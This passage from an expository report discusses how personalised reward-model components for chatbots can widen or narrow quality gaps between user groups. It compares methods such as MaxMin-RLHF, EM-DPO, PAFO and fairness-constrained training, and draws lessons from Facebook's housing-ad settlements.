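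These changes limited what advertisers could choose, but Facebook's algorithms still decided which eligible users saw each advert. The Justice Department sued in June 2022, alleging that those algorithms also discriminated in housing. Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled. It paid the maximum penalty of $115,054, dropped a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to reduce differences by race and sex between the people eligible to see a housing advert and the people who saw it.

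Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether an inferred affinity legally counts as race. But Facebook ended up removing the categories despite arguing that they recorded only interests. A developer who says that a component records only taste would be making much the same argument. The 2022 case also suggests that removing a category's name is not enough if an algorithm can reproduce the pattern from behaviour.

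An unnamed component that makes answers longer is much less objectionable than Facebook's categories, which had ethnic names and which advertisers could pay to use to exclude people. A company's practice would be closer to Facebook's if it labelled its components with group names or let other businesses select users by component.

### When components protect minorities

Developers should not simply remove the components, because a single reward function can fit the majority's preferences at a minority's expense. Chakraborty and colleagues trained one reward model on simulated raters from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 70% of the first group's choices and 67% of the second's. When the second group was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 42% for the first group, which is worse than guessing, and rose to 72% for the second.

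Components should therefore be compared with whatever would replace them. Suppose a single function gave group X an average quality of 0.78 and group Y 0.66. Components that gave them 0.765 and 0.7375 would reduce the gap from 0.12 to 0.0275 and leave Y better off. An auditor who compared the components only with perfect equality would recommend a change that hurt Y, the group it was meant to help. Concept erasure also hurts a minority if it removes the preferences that let the system serve that group well.

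A single reward function is not neutral between groups. The reward models that Elle tested tended to fit the same groups badly, although the fit depended more on the model than on the group.

Components don't automatically protect minorities, though. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested personalised reward models on users with rare preferences, who did not necessarily belong to a demographic minority. On one benchmark, an ordinary reward model predicted 57% of these users' choices correctly. Among the personalised models, variational preference learning predicted 50%, another method 34% and a third 70%. All four models predicted between 87% and 89% of the majority's choices correctly. Training optimises for overall accuracy, so even a model that can represent rare preferences may not learn them well.

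There is also little evidence from real people. If the null result that Eldagla and colleagues found for personal weights holds for a deployed model, its components probably do little to protect minorities, and the company has little reason to keep them. The auditor can test this by serving held-out people from each group twice, once with their own user vectors and once with the average vector, and comparing the results.

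### Helping the worst-served group

Some methods use the components in training but combine them into a single chatbot for everyone. The company then doesn't route users by component or need their vectors.

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, maximises the lowest average reward of any group. At each step, it finds the component with the lowest reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that reward. In three simulated experiments, the resulting chatbot's answers beat the original model's between 56% and 60% of the time when GPT-4 judged them by the second group's preferences. Chatbots trained with a single reward on data split ten to one against that group won only 45% or 46% of the time.

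That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from evenly split data. Compared with a single reward model trained on an even split, its advantage for the second group was eight points in one experiment and two or three in the others. With only 50 test prompts, differences that small could be due to chance, although the method did better for both groups in all three experiments.

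EM-DPO's final stage minimises regret instead. A group's regret is the difference between the reward it would get from its own best model and the reward it gets from the shared one:

regret of k = (reward of k from its own best model) − (reward of k from the shared model)

The method gives more weight to components with high regret and retrains to reduce the largest regret. Chidambaram and colleagues tested it on the simulated raters from four countries. The worst-served learned group had a regret of 1.73, compared with 3.18 under a single, ordinarily trained model. On the simulated personalities, the improvement was smaller, from 4.14 to 3.44.

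The two objectives can favour different chatbots. Suppose group A could get a reward of at most 5 and group B at most 9. Chatbot P gives both groups 5, while chatbot Q gives A 4 and B 8. Maximising the lowest reward favours P, but minimising the largest regret favours Q, because Q leaves each group 1 short of its best, whereas P leaves B 4 short.

Regret also stays the same when a constant is added to all of a group's scores, because it is the difference between two of those scores. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding 3 to all of group A's scores changes none of its predicted choices. In the example, though, it would make the lowest reward 5 under P and 7 under Q, and the first method would switch to Q although nobody's preferences had changed. A developer who uses MaxMin-RLHF should therefore put the components' scores on a common scale first.

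Both methods protect the groups that the model has learned, not religious or ethnic groups, so a minority spread across several components could still do badly. But improving a weak component often helps. In the 400-rater example, raising component 2 from 0.70 to 0.75 would shrink the gap between X and Y from 2.75 to 1.5 points without making anyone worse off.

PAFO is designed to achieve that kind of improvement by training a specialist model for each preference group, then training one shared model to reproduce each specialist's judgements on its own group's comparisons. On a second benchmark, accuracy for minority preferences rose from 69.7% to 74.5%, while accuracy for the majority stayed near 78%. Giving minority users more weight in training raised their accuracy to 72.7% but lowered majority accuracy by two points. PAFO requires information about who belongs to which preference group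 during training, but not afterwards.

### Requiring equal quality

A developer can also write equality into the training objective. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, define a reward model as fair if a measure of its performance differs between any two groups by no more than a chosen tolerance. One version uses the average probability that the model gives to the answer a person preferred. Training then minimises

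prediction error + λ × (violation of the limit)

and raises λ for as long as the model breaks the limit. A stricter version compares groups separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Another compares them only among people who share a characteristic that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age in a teaching app.

Unlike the worst-group methods, this method can target religion or ethnicity directly, but it needs those labels for the training data. Its guarantee is weakest for small groups, because the margin of error depends on the size of the smallest group. To save computation, it compares every group with one reference group, so with a tolerance of two points, two other groups could differ by four points.

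Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on questions that invite stereotypes about the people described. One model trained with the constraint on average probability had a bias score of 6.8, compared with 14.7 for the original language model, and its accuracy on ambiguous questions was less than a point lower. Because the comparison was not with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, the constraint may not explain the whole difference. The test also doesn't show whether users from different groups get equally good answers, since it measures stereotypes about the people in the questions.

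The gap between groups can also be closed by making the better-served group worse off. In the 400-rater example, lowering every component to 0.70 would close the gap without helping anyone. Reports should therefore give each group's quality before and after the change, as well as the gap. In the United States, a developer who adjusts a hiring system by race to avoid disparate impact may also face a claim of disparate treatment, so developers should get legal advice before they start building such an adjustment.

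### Letting users see and change their component

Yan and colleagues object that people cannot see, contest or opt out of personalisation based on implied identity. A settings page could let users do all three. It would have to describe what each component does, for example "shorter answers with fewer alternatives", because users would not understand a list of 20 numbers, and a label like "religious users" would be offensive and often wrong.

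An accurate description may be hard to write. In the test of MiCRo, descriptions of the components barely matched how the model used them. If the company can't say what a component does, users can't make an informed choice about it, which is a reason to simplify the model. The system also has to preserve users' choices, because if it keeps updating the vector from their behaviour, it may gradually move them back to the component they rejected.

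User control helps the people who use it, but most people leave settings alone. If 10% of the people in component 2 switched to component 1, the gap in the example would shrink only from 2.75 to 2.5 points. Turning personalisation off would also return users with unusual preferences to answers designed for the majority. A more useful setting would let people choose among several components, with the average as one option.

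### Keeping components out of decisions on jobs, credit and housing

Facebook's settlements suggest a simpler rule of barring components from decisions where a small gap can do serious harm and the law is strictest. A company could forbid using user vectors to rank job applicants, set loan terms or choose tenants. The ban needs no attribute labels, and an auditor can check it by tracing which systems read the vectors. The company would lose little, because someone's taste in chatbot answers is poor evidence of whether they will repay a loan.

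The boundary is harder to draw inside a conversation. A user who asks which jobs to apply for, or whether they qualify for a mortgage, isn't receiving a formal decision, but an answer that leaves out options could affect them just as much. The company could use the average vector for all such questions, though that would bring back the problem of outvoted minorities.

It may be better to let components change the presentation of a reply but not its substance. The system would first produce a list of facts and options without using the vector, then use the vector to adapt the reply's length, tone and order. Someone who likes short answers would get a shorter explanation of each benefit they might claim, not a shorter list of benefits. An auditor could test this by sending the same question from accounts with different vectors and checking every reply against the list. The auditor would also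 need to check the order, because people may never read the options at the bottom.
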